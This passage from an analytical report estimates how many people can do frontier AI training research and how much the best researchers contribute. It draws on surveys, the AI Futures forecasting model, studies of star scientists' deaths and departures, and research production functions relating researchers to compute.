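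The next step is to estimate the average number of people with relevant experience at each organisation. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted an average of 379 people per laboratory at the five in the table. It missed 41 percent of the experts in the test profiles, so the true average could be above 600. But the five include two of the largest laboratories in the world, and many of the people it accepted may never have worked on a large run. A middle value of 250 allows for this and is reasonably consistent with DeepSeek's 356 authors.

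Some people with this experience have since left for universities, finance or small start-ups. The multiplier for them is a guess.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that train models on thousands of chips | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Average number of people at each with experience of such runs | 100 | 250 | 600 |
| Multiplier to include people who have left | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
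| People with frontier experience | 1,650 | 8,125 | 36,000 |
| Share who have directed a large run | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| People who have directed a large run | 33 | 406 | 3,240 |

The middle estimate is about 8,000 people. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of people at each organisation. The high value for that number is six times the low value, which accounts for 58 percent of the estimate's range on a logarithmic scale. Laboratories could settle most of this question by publishing how many of their staff work on training.

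The extremes are unlikely because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, we can combine them by squaring each one on a logarithmic scale, adding the squares and taking the square root. This narrows the range to about 3,000 to 22,000 people.

The number who have directed a large run is far smaller. About 9 percent of the people DeepSeek credited for R1 were core contributors, but core contributors aren't necessarily in charge, so 9 percent is the high estimate of the share who have directed a run. The middle estimate of about 400 people is consistent with Tencent's guess nine years ago that fewer than 1,000 people could steer AI research. The difference matters for the argument about indispensable researchers, because twenty people are 0.25 percent of those with frontier experience but 5 percent of those who have directed a run.

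A second calculation adds people who could do this work but haven't had the chance. It starts with people who already do machine-learning research and asks what share could contribute to large-scale work after a year at a laboratory with enough chips:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active machine-learning researchers | 30,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who could do useful large-scale research after a year | 5% | 20% | 50% |
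| Additional people who could do it | 1,500 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| Total, including people with frontier experience | 3,150 | 24,125 | 136,000 |

The low value for active researchers is slightly more than the largest plausible number of NeurIPS authors in 2025. The middle value comes from the updated count for 21 conferences, and the high value is less than a third of the AI Index's count of authors and inventors, including those in China. The total is slightly too high because the calculation ignores the overlap between published researchers and people who already work at frontier laboratories.

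The share of conference authors who could learn the work is the most uncertain step in this estimate, with a tenfold range and almost no direct evidence. DeepSeek's success with new graduates and doctoral interns suggests the share is more than a few percent. But DeepSeek chose those people from the top Chinese universities, so their success is little evidence about a typical conference author. A laboratory could measure the share by hiring a random sample of authors and seeing how many were useful a year later, but no company has much reason to.

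The middle estimate of 24,000 is consistent with Sam Altman's guess that at least tens of thousands of people are capable of the work. But it includes everyone who could do useful work, whether or not they could have the best ideas.

### New doctorates and people who change fields

Universities, the most obvious source of new researchers, produce few AI specialists. The CEA found that American universities awarded 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 1,484 in computer science in 2022. Many of the computer science graduates could also work on AI. Together, these 1,689 people equal about a fifth of the middle estimate of how many people have frontier experience. If one in ten joined a team that trains large models, they would add about 170 people a year, or 2 percent of that estimate.

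The number of doctorates is also growing slowly. From 2015 to 2022, American doctorates relevant to AI software grew by 2.9 percent a year, while bachelor's and master's degrees grew by more than 8 percent. Job adverts that listed AI software skills grew by 31.7 percent a year, though the CEA warns that degrees and adverts are too different to compare directly. Most of the adverts were presumably for people who would apply existing methods, so their growth doesn't show that the shortage of people who can do large-scale research grew as quickly.

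China awarded 65 percent more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States in 2018, and 99 percent more in 2022. These doctorates cover many fields besides AI, such as meteorology and forest engineering, and the CEA calculated that the United States still produced 90 percent more top AI researchers with doctorates than China. The CEA took this as a sign that American graduates may be better prepared for advanced AI work, though its measure of a top researcher depends on publishing at one conference.

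A doctorate isn't essential. Only 42 percent of the American authors and inventors in the AI Index have one, and OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school. The CEA therefore treats people who change fields as a separate source of talent, along with new graduates and immigrants. Thousands of mathematicians and other scientists already have much of the necessary training, and high pay gives them a reason to switch, so the pool of researchers could grow much faster than the number of doctorates.

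How long retraining takes depends on the job. The consultants in the three-day trial could implement a new research method almost at once because they already knew how to build and train models. Beginners need longer. In 2018 Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagne, thought new university courses would take at least three or four years to ease the shortage. The work of doctoral interns and recent graduates at DeepSeek suggests that a strong student can become useful on a large model within a few years of starting research. Learning to direct a training run probably takes longer still, since a person has to see several succeed or fail.

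Training programmes for researchers are small. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has supported several hundred people since 2021, according to Schons and colleagues. Few of these programmes could teach people to train large models, even with more money, because participants would also need the chips to do it.

### Learning without a large cluster

Newcomers can learn a lot on cheap hardware. Anyone with $100 can now train a model like GPT-2, make mistakes and try again. Schons and colleagues looked for this level of skill. Newcomers can also use small models to learn how to design a fair experiment and search properly for good settings. Public guides such as Hugging Face's training playbook describe many of the problems that appear later.

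People without experience at a leading laboratory have managed fairly large training runs. EleutherAI, a group that began with volunteers and very little money, trained a model with 20 billion parameters. Its researchers also introduced a small change to the Transformer that Google later used in PaLM, a much larger model.

Some problems appear only in full-size training runs, as Moonshot's researchers found with the Muon optimizer. A person also can't learn to keep thousands of chips running by using eight. A shortage of clusters therefore probably limits how many people can get an innovation working at full scale more than it limits how many can start developing one.

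Growth in the number of people who can finish innovations depends on how many newcomers laboratories allow to work on their large runs. If each of the 25 organisations in the middle estimate trained 50 new people a year and nobody left, the pool of 8,125 would double in six and a half years. If they trained 100 each, it would double in just over three. Governments can help a little by providing chips to people outside companies, as the US National Science Foundation does through its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot. Such programmes give researchers more practice, but not necessarily on thousands of chips at once.

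### Migration between China and the United States

Migration changes where researchers work, not how many there are worldwide. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, compiled the best-known record of it by tracing the careers of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo treated them as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers because the conference accepts about that share of papers.

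According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of these researchers whose first degree was from China rose from 29 to 47 percent in those three years. Over the same period, the share of all NeurIPS authors with Chinese employers rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share with American employers fell from 59 to 42 percent.

The number of researchers in the United States may have grown even as the American share fell. NeurIPS accepted 87 percent more papers in 2022 than in 2019. If the number of authors grew equally fast, the number working for American employers rose by about a third, and the number working for Chinese employers rose almost fivefold. The Chinese increase would be too large for returning emigrants alone to explain. Most of it came from China training new researchers and keeping them.

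Researchers in general were moving abroad less. In 2022, 42 percent of MacroPolo's sample worked outside their home country, down from 55 percent in 2019. Nearly all the researchers with first degrees from India had gone abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth were working in India. Most foreigners who completed a doctorate in the United States still stayed there. The CEA combined MacroPolo's data with degree statistics and estimated that about as many people with AI-related doctorates came to the United States as left.

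Immigration rules affect these choices. The CEA cites evidence that 60 percent of foreigners with AI doctorates in the United States had immigration difficulties, compared with 12 percent of those in other countries. Over half of those who left said such problems had influenced their decision. These problems could affect many new researchers, because non-citizens earned 59 percent of American doctorates in AI-related fields in 2022.

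Newer data suggest a much sharper change. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the past year. These figures imply that arrivals were still at 55 percent of their 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the total fall happened in a single year. Part of that could be a delay in the data, since people who have just moved may not yet have published a paper or updated a profile from their new address.

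More researchers still enter the United States than leave it, according to Fortune (2026), which reported on the same study. ThePrint reported that India had the largest net loss of AI talent in 2025, more than twice Canada's. But Zeki, which supplied the AI Index's data on authors and inventors, doesn't identify talent in China, so these figures may miss many moves between China and the United States.

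The number of people in the world who can do large-scale research depends mostly on whether people get to work on large runs wherever they live. A Chinese graduate who once would have had to join an American laboratory to do this can now do it at DeepSeek or Moonshot. If fewer people move to the United States, American laboratories will have fewer candidates, but the world may have just as many capable researchers, spread across more companies that don't share their methods.

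## How much more the best researchers contribute

About 8,000 people may have experience with large training runs. Losing 20 of them could barely affect the field or set it back considerably, depending largely on how much better they are than their replacements. Nobody has published a direct measurement of this gap at a frontier laboratory, so forecasters who needed a number asked small groups of researchers to guess.

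### What laboratory employees guessed

The best-known figures come from the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to estimate how much faster research would go if AI systems as good as the best human researcher did all of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

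In the published paraphrase of the question, respondents estimate how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4.

The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25. If taste and engineering skill multiply, better engineering would account for the remaining factor of about 1.9, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate.

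No real company consists entirely of median researchers, so raising everyone to the level of the best would yield a gain of less than 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company's actual mix of staff already captures half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a gain of √6.25 = 2.5 times. No survey question covered this assumption. They gave the 2.5 figure a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 5, which, on the same assumption, corresponds to about 1.6 to 25 for a company made up entirely of median researchers.

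The 2.5 figure applies to replacing a laboratory's current staff. The 6.25 figure applies to replacing one uniform workforce with another, such as replacing a thousand copies of an AI system that matches the median researcher with a thousand copies of one that matches the best. Using 2.5 in the second case would underestimate the gain.

All this is weak evidence. Eight friends of the forecasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, and none of them has seen a lab where everyone is as good as the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to differences in salary, but the superstar effect makes pay a poor guide to ability.

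### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes a later and more detailed forecasting model. The model separates coding, which determines how fast a laboratory can carry out experiments, from research taste. One parameter is the ratio of the value the top researcher gets from each experiment to the value the median researcher gets. If this ratio is high, an AI system speeds up research a great deal as its taste improves from the middle of the human range to the top.

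The modellers assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a group of 1,000, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. They also assume that taste is lognormal, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.5. They acknowledge that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

A survey of 12 people offers a little support for the lognormal shape. From its answers, the modellers calculated the ratio of how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top to how much it rises per standard deviation between the median and the top. Under a lognormal distribution, this ratio would be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if respondents were imagining 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they were imagining 100. So the respondents did not think taste rises any faster near the top than the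 model assumes. But these answers are also guesses, and the modellers put little weight on them.

Other forecasters don't treat taste as a separate skill. One is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores the later stages. This makes the model simpler, with 8 parameters instead of 33, but it can't show what would happen if AI systems developed much better taste than people.

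Taste can also be measured by experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts worked on each of eight research problems. They described their experiments and an AI agent wrote and ran the code, so their own coding ability made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. A researcher who reaches the same score as someone else in half the computing time counts as having twice the taste.

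Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a standard for testing AI models, so they used the best human attempt at each problem rather than comparing the experts with one another. But their transcripts give an idea of what good taste looks like. The strongest experts began by checking how much their results varied from run to run. They later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation, which kept them from spending hours on noise. If 20 experts worked on each problem, the same method could replace guesses about the gap between researchers with a measurement, at least for this kind of work.

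### What a 3.7-fold gap implies

If taste is lognormal, we can calculate how much of a laboratory's total comes from its best people. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which we can round to three. The spread of the logarithm of taste, σ, is then ln(3.7) ÷ 3, or about 0.44. The top share is:

share = Φ(σ − z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the median at which the top group begins, which is 1.28 for the top 10 percent and 2.33 for the top 1 percent. Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x. The top 10 percent therefore supply Φ(0.44 − 1.28), or about 20 percent of the total, and the top 1 percent supply Φ(0.44 − 2.33), or about 3 percent. Larger gaps give these results:

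| Taste of someone three standard deviations above the median | Share from the top 10 percent | Share from the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times the median | 20% | 3% |
| 6.25 times | 25% | 4% |
| 25 times | 42% | 11% |
| About 1,000 times | 85% | 50% |

The top 1 percent of researchers would supply half of the total only if someone three standard deviations above the median were about 1,000 times as good as the median researcher. If that ratio were 25, the upper end of the interval implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions, the top 1 percent would supply only about a tenth.

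In a laboratory of 1,000 people with a 3.7-fold gap between the best researchers and the median, the ten best would supply 3 percent of all contributions. If contributions simply add up, losing those ten would slow the laboratory by about 3 percent. So someone can accept that the best researchers are several times as good as the median and still think no small group is indispensable.

The real distribution may have a different shape. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that companies try not to hire anyone below a certain standard. This would cut off the lower end of the distribution, so the median researcher would be closer to the worst than to the best.

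### Leaders who set direction

The AI Futures Model treats a laboratory's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, and the shares above are based on the same assumption. Averaging doesn't account for someone who decides what hundreds of other people work on. The top few people in a laboratory may add far more than their share of the average, because their choices determine how valuable everyone else's work is.

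The modellers accept this criticism. They had meant to replace the average with a different formula but ran out of time. They think a more faithful model would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls, which would make the model much more complicated.

The formula that relates researchers' taste to a laboratory's output can matter more than the gap between the best researcher and the median. In our laboratory of 1,000 people, total taste is about 1,100 times that of a median researcher. If output is proportional to total taste, replacing the best person with a median researcher lowers the total by 2.7 times the median's taste, or a quarter of one percent. If output instead depends equally on the leader's taste and on everyone else's, so that it is proportional to the square root of the leader's taste, replacing a leader who is 3.7 times as good as the median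 with a median researcher would cut output by 48 percent.

A sensible laboratory would promote its second-best researcher instead. In a group of 1,000 people whose taste is lognormally distributed, the second-best has about 3.4 times the taste of the median, so output would fall by only 4 percent. A leader's judgement can therefore be extremely valuable even though the laboratory could do nearly as well under someone else. This assumes that the laboratory can identify its second-best researcher and that this person already knows enough about the training runs to take over.

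Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 2.5 fits better if good researchers improve their colleagues' work, for example by choosing the experiments, than if a company's research depends only on its researchers' average taste. Suppose taste is lognormally distributed and the company's best person is 6.25 times as good as the median. Average taste is then only 1.2 times the median, so raising everyone to the best person's level would improve research by a factor of about 5 if only the average mattered. A gain of only 2.5 implies that a real company already does 2.5 times as well as one made up of median researchers.

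### Why authorship is more concentrated

Authorship of major innovations is much more concentrated than a 3.7-fold gap in taste would suggest. Counting a match each time two papers share an author, the 23 papers on Cottier and colleagues' list contain 49 matches. If their authors were drawn at random from 10,000 equally likely people, there would be 1.4 matches on average.

The number of matches is a better test of differences in ability here than the Gini coefficient, because it depends on whether the same people appear repeatedly. In such a large field, the Gini coefficient would be close to 1 even if everyone were equally able.

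Suppose that each person's chance of a credit is proportional to their taste and that taste is lognormal. In a pool of N people, the expected number of matches is:

M = (13,978 ÷ N) × e^(σ²)

The first part is the number of pairs of author places on different papers divided by the size of the pool, and the second is the increase caused by differences in taste. Calculations made for this reference give the following results:

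| People with a realistic chance of a credit | Taste of someone three standard deviations above the median | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The same as everyone's | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 times the median | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 33 times | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 285 times | 49 |
| 345 | 3.7 times | 49 |

The 33-fold gap allows for frontier laboratories selecting their staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at these companies has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. If the best researcher at such a company has 3.25 times the taste of its median researcher, that person would have roughly 10 to 33 times the taste of the worldwide median. Even a 33-fold gap gives only about five matches in a pool of 10,000. Taste alone would explain all 49 only if the gap were 285-fold.

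A small pool explains the matches much more easily. With only 345 people in a position to produce these innovations, a 3.7-fold gap is enough to explain them. A pool this small is plausible because most of the innovations came from a few companies with plenty of computing power. OpenAI averaged only 31 publishing authors a year and produced 5 of the 26 innovations, so some of its researchers were almost bound to appear more than once.

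Early access to computing power therefore probably accounts for a good deal of the repetition. But the matches aren't independent, since many come from the GPT-3 team's repeated collaborations. Companies also hired some of these people because they were unusually good, which makes access hard to separate from ability. And a small pool doesn't easily explain Noam Shazeer, who appears on six of the 23 papers. With 345 people and a 3.7-fold gap, the chance that anyone would appear on that many is only about 4 percent.

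### Luck

Luck alone would spread credits across many researchers, since someone who gets lucky once is no more likely than anyone else to get lucky again. But luck can magnify the effect of a difference in taste if only exceptional results count as major innovations.

Suppose that the value of a result is the researcher's taste multiplied by luck, and that luck is also lognormal, with each standard deviation of luck making the result 2.7 times as valuable. Suppose too that a major innovation is a result so valuable that a median researcher produces one in 1,000 attempts. Someone with 3.7 times the taste needs only 27 percent as much luck, and so succeeds about 37 times in 1,000 attempts, or 37 times as often as the median researcher.

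If luck varies twice as much on a logarithmic scale, the advantage falls from 37-fold to about 7-fold. Even a 37-fold advantage would produce only five or six matches in a pool of 10,000, because very few people are far enough above the median to benefit this much. The pool would still have to be much smaller, about 1,100 people, to produce 49 matches.

Research on scientific careers supports the idea that taste and luck multiply. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang, Deville and colleagues, 2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Scientists often do their best-known work early in their careers because they publish more papers then, so they have more chances.

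Sinatra's team found that a model based on luck alone couldn't reproduce the careers they studied. In their model, a paper's impact is Q × p, where p is luck and varies by paper, while Q belongs to the scientist and stays much the same throughout a career. Two scientists who publish equally often can therefore differ consistently in impact. By this account, Shazeer's run of successful papers is what we would expect from someone with a high Q who made many attempts, though we couldn't have predicted which ones would succeed.

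But Q reflects more than ability. Sinatra's team estimated it from citations, and a scientist at a famous institution with good equipment may attract more citations for work of the same quality. A machine learning researcher who had thousands of chips throughout their career would also appear to have a stable personal advantage.

### Reputation

A first success can also make later ones more likely, because it brings money, colleagues and attention. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose grant applications had scored just above the line for funding with those whose applications had scored just below it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the others.

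Something similar must happen in AI. A researcher with Shazeer's reputation is likely to get more chips, stronger colleagues and a better chance that the company will adopt their ideas.

A doubling of funding seems unlikely to explain by itself how often people with one credit got another. On Cottier and colleagues' list, 30 of the 174 author credits (17 percent) went to people who already had at least one. If the pool had 10,000 people, those who already had a credit would have made up less than 1 percent of it on average, so they would have been more than 20 times as likely as others to get the next one. Reputation could contribute much more if it determines who joins the small group with enough chips, in which case it is one reason the pool is small.

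### Whether the estimates of taste are too low

The surveys may understate the gap, because respondents compared people inside frontier laboratories, all of whom had passed a demanding selection process. The median conference author in the wider field may be much further behind the best.

Choosing experiments is also only part of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their experts fixed problems, so the experts couldn't show skill at finding a better problem. An AI model classified 20 percent of the experts' final submissions as following an existing recipe, 72 percent as combining known methods, and 8 percent as changing the structure of a known method. None contained a structural component new to the literature. If the largest differences between researchers lie in finding new problems or inventing new components, a test like this would miss them. The surveys of laboratory employees might miss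 them too, because respondents probably had everyday research in mind.

The true gap in major innovations could therefore plausibly be several times larger than 3.7. A moderate gap in taste can produce most of the observed concentration if only a few hundred or a thousand people have enough chips and the standard for success is high, so taste doesn't have to be 285 times as good at the top. Shazeer is the main reason to think that at least one person was further ahead than a moderate gap would suggest.

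### What happens when leading researchers die

Sudden deaths come close to an experiment in removing a field's best researchers, because the deaths have nothing to do with how well a project was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Afterwards, their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower.

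The decline depended more on whether a collaborator worked on similar ideas to the star's than on whether they worked nearby. This suggests that the collaborators mainly lost the star's ideas, rather than help with equipment or administration. A lasting decline of 5 to 8 percent is a real loss, but it would probably have been larger if most collaborators had depended on the star.

A star scientist's death can even have a positive effect on the field as a whole. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died. After the death, the star's former collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

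The researchers concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still active in a field. A star can therefore make important discoveries and also discourage others from making them. If so, counting the star's papers overstates how much the field would lose without the star, because some alternative work appears only after the star is gone.

### What happens when they leave

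From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger compared German university departments that lost people with those that didn't. He found no sign that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed became less productive, even when the people they lost were among the best in their subjects.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger found that losing scientists reduced the departments' own output for decades, whereas departments recovered from wartime bombing of their buildings. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they attract other good researchers. In AI laboratories, a famous researcher's main contribution may sometimes be attracting people to work with them.

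AI laboratories have lost many leading researchers, but the effects of these departures are harder to interpret. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who each appear on three of the papers in Cottier and colleagues' list, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 two years later. Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 four months later, although work on reasoning models had begun before he left. Both companies remain at the frontier, with models among the strongest systems that Jaffe and Sherburn tested in 2026.

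OpenAI evidently could continue without the people who left to found Anthropic, which counts against the view that it depended on any of them. But the new company caught up despite OpenAI's long head start, which is evidence that Anthropic's founders were unusually capable. They also took their tacit knowledge with them and later raised enormous sums for computing power, so we can't tell how far Anthropic would have got with the same money and different founders.

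Meta may have suffered more from losing researchers. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on its first Llama model, left in 2023 to co-found the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama 3 was still a leading open model in 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025, and Meta then began spending heavily to recruit outside researchers. The departures could have contributed to Llama 4's shortcomings, but so could decisions about management, data or model design.

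These cases are much weaker evidence than the studies of deaths and dismissals. Researchers may leave because a project is going badly, or because it has gone so well that investors will fund them to start a company. Laboratories that can afford to replace departing researchers are also more likely to stay at the frontier and attract our attention.

### How far findings from other sciences carry over

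Stable personal differences and a great deal of luck probably both matter in machine learning too, because Sinatra's team found the same pattern in several sciences. But the differences may not be the same size, because a life scientist can often run many modest experiments on one laboratory's budget, while someone who directs a large training run makes a few very expensive choices that affect hundreds of colleagues.

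The effects of losing a star are less likely to carry over to machine learning. When a star in the life sciences died, newcomers could enter the field because they could read the star's papers and apply for the same grants. An outsider with a better way to train a large model needs thousands of chips to prove it, and may not know which methods the leading laboratories have already tried in secret. That would make it harder for newcomers to fill the gap. But several frontier laboratories are working on similar problems at once, so people who could take over may already have the chips they need.

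Delays also matter more in AI. Waldinger followed departments for decades, and a field of biology can recover from a researcher's death over several years, but AI methods improve so quickly that even a one-year delay would be a serious setback.

The departures from OpenAI and Meta show how well a company can manage without particular people, but not how well the field could, because they all kept working in it.

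## What additional researchers add to the pace of progress

The number of people doing machine-learning research is growing quickly. How much newcomers speed up progress depends on whether they have chips to test their ideas and whether others would have done the same work anyway.

### The research production function

Economists use a formula called the research production function to relate the rate of progress to researchers, computing power and existing knowledge. Charles Jones proposed the standard form in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapted it to AI laboratories. Rearranged to give a growth rate, their version is:

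g = θ × F(K, H)^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of a laboratory's methods, and g is A's proportional growth rate. F combines the number of researchers, H, with experiment compute, K, into a single amount of research input. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ accounts for the penalty when people work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling research input produces only 62 percent more progress, because some teams try the same ideas or wait for the same results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A researcher who works twice as fast avoids much of the penalty, since one person rarely repeats their own experiments by accident.

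The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given amount of research by 29 percent. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years. If λ is 1, the country then has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

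The formula treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides AI research into many tasks that can't easily replace one another. On that assumption, hiring more people to propose ideas helps little if nobody has time to write the code to test them.

### How many researchers a fixed number of chips can use

How much an extra researcher adds also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a laboratory can use more researchers to make up for less computing power, or the reverse. It is high if careful thought can replace many experiments, and low if every idea needs a large experiment no matter how carefully it has been thought through.

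Suppose researchers and computing power have equal weight and σ is one half. The research input is then:

F = 2KH ÷ (K + H)

If computing power (K) and the number of researchers (H) both start at 1, research input (F) is also 1. Doubling the researchers while computing power stays fixed raises F to (2 × 1 × 2) ÷ (1 + 2) = 1.33, an increase of a third. Having ten times as many researchers raises it to 1.82. F never reaches 2, however many people the laboratory hires, because the new researchers lack the chips to test their ideas.

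If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(KH), and adding researchers can raise research input without limit. Doubling the number of researchers raises input by 41 percent, and a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the input. The two assumptions lead to fairly similar results for a single doubling (33 and 41 percent), but the results differ much more for very large increases.

The weights matter too. If σ is 1 but computing power has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers adds only 26 percent.

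### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If the two are easy to substitute, the laboratories should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. For example, if wages double relative to the price of computing power and a laboratory then uses twice as much computing power per employee, σ is 1. If it uses six times as much, σ is about 2.58.

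The main estimate was 2.58, from 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. This would mean that researchers and computing power are very good substitutes.

In a second version, they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A useful experiment may have to be close in size to the leading models, and those models keep growing. If a laboratory gets ten times as much computing power but its models also take ten times as much to train, it can't run any more of these experiments than before. The estimate in this version fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A zero value would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

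The two versions disagree because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were using chips in place of people. But if experiments were getting more expensive, laboratories presumably spent more of their budgets on them because they couldn't do without the experiments.

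The table shows what each estimate would imply if researchers and computing power had equal weight and computing power stayed fixed. It treats −0.10 as zero.

| Number of researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times as many | 1.00 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.6 |
| 100 times as many | 1.00 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.00 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

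Whitfill and Wu are rightly cautious about both results. Their headcounts include product and operations staff, and they had to estimate many wages from job adverts and similar sources. They also assumed that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This last assumption weakens the second estimate most. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio never changes, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run doesn't change either. The same training figures also appear on both sides of the equation they fitted, which leaves only changes in headcount to explain. Their simulations give this estimate a standard error of 0.42, so a true elasticity of one half wouldn't be surprising.

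The first estimate varies with the data and method. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but any value below 1 implies a ceiling. At 0.89, the ceiling would hardly matter for hiring in practice, because with equal weights it would be around 300 times the original research input.

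Better data would help more than better statistics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, asks AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research. With several years of those figures, nobody would have to assume that the ratio of research to training compute is always one third.

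### What researchers expect

In March 2024 Forethought asked the five researchers it interviewed to imagine that their company had 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. With 900 times as much research labour, they thought AI progress might become between 2 and 20 times faster, though they were very unsure.

Their range fits the formula quite well. With equal weights and no penalty for parallel work, 900 times as much labour would give almost exactly twice the research input if σ is one half, and 30 times as much if σ is 1. Hiring 900 times as many people working at ordinary speed would probably help less than the scenario suggests, because they would duplicate more of one another's work.

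Most interviewees expected experiments to be the main constraint on progress, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much extra thought could help. One believed that many people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so a company with more time to think might find more of the best ones.

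The interviewees' answers also depended on the kind of research. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so additional researchers could complete many more of them. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with a little more training, uses a small fraction of a company's computing power, and one interviewee said a lack of talent limits it more than a lack of chips. Additional staff would help less with large runs, since teams have usually removed most of the bugs at smaller scales.

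Jaffe and Sherburn tested directly whether more thinking can replace computing power, using an AI model as the researcher. When they made it keep reasoning between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with its chips, and the total cost rose by 53 percent. But the 95 percent interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The experiment covered only problems that fit on one chip.

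### Returns to software research

Another approach compares how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, without using σ. The ratio λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total effort so far doubles. If returns are 1.4 and effort grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency grows by roughly 14 percent a year in the long run.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. The other estimates cover the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems, the data needed for reinforcement learning, and two older types of mathematical software. Linear programming solvers find the best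 plan under a set of limits, and satisfiability solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

| Area | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| The American economy, from Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
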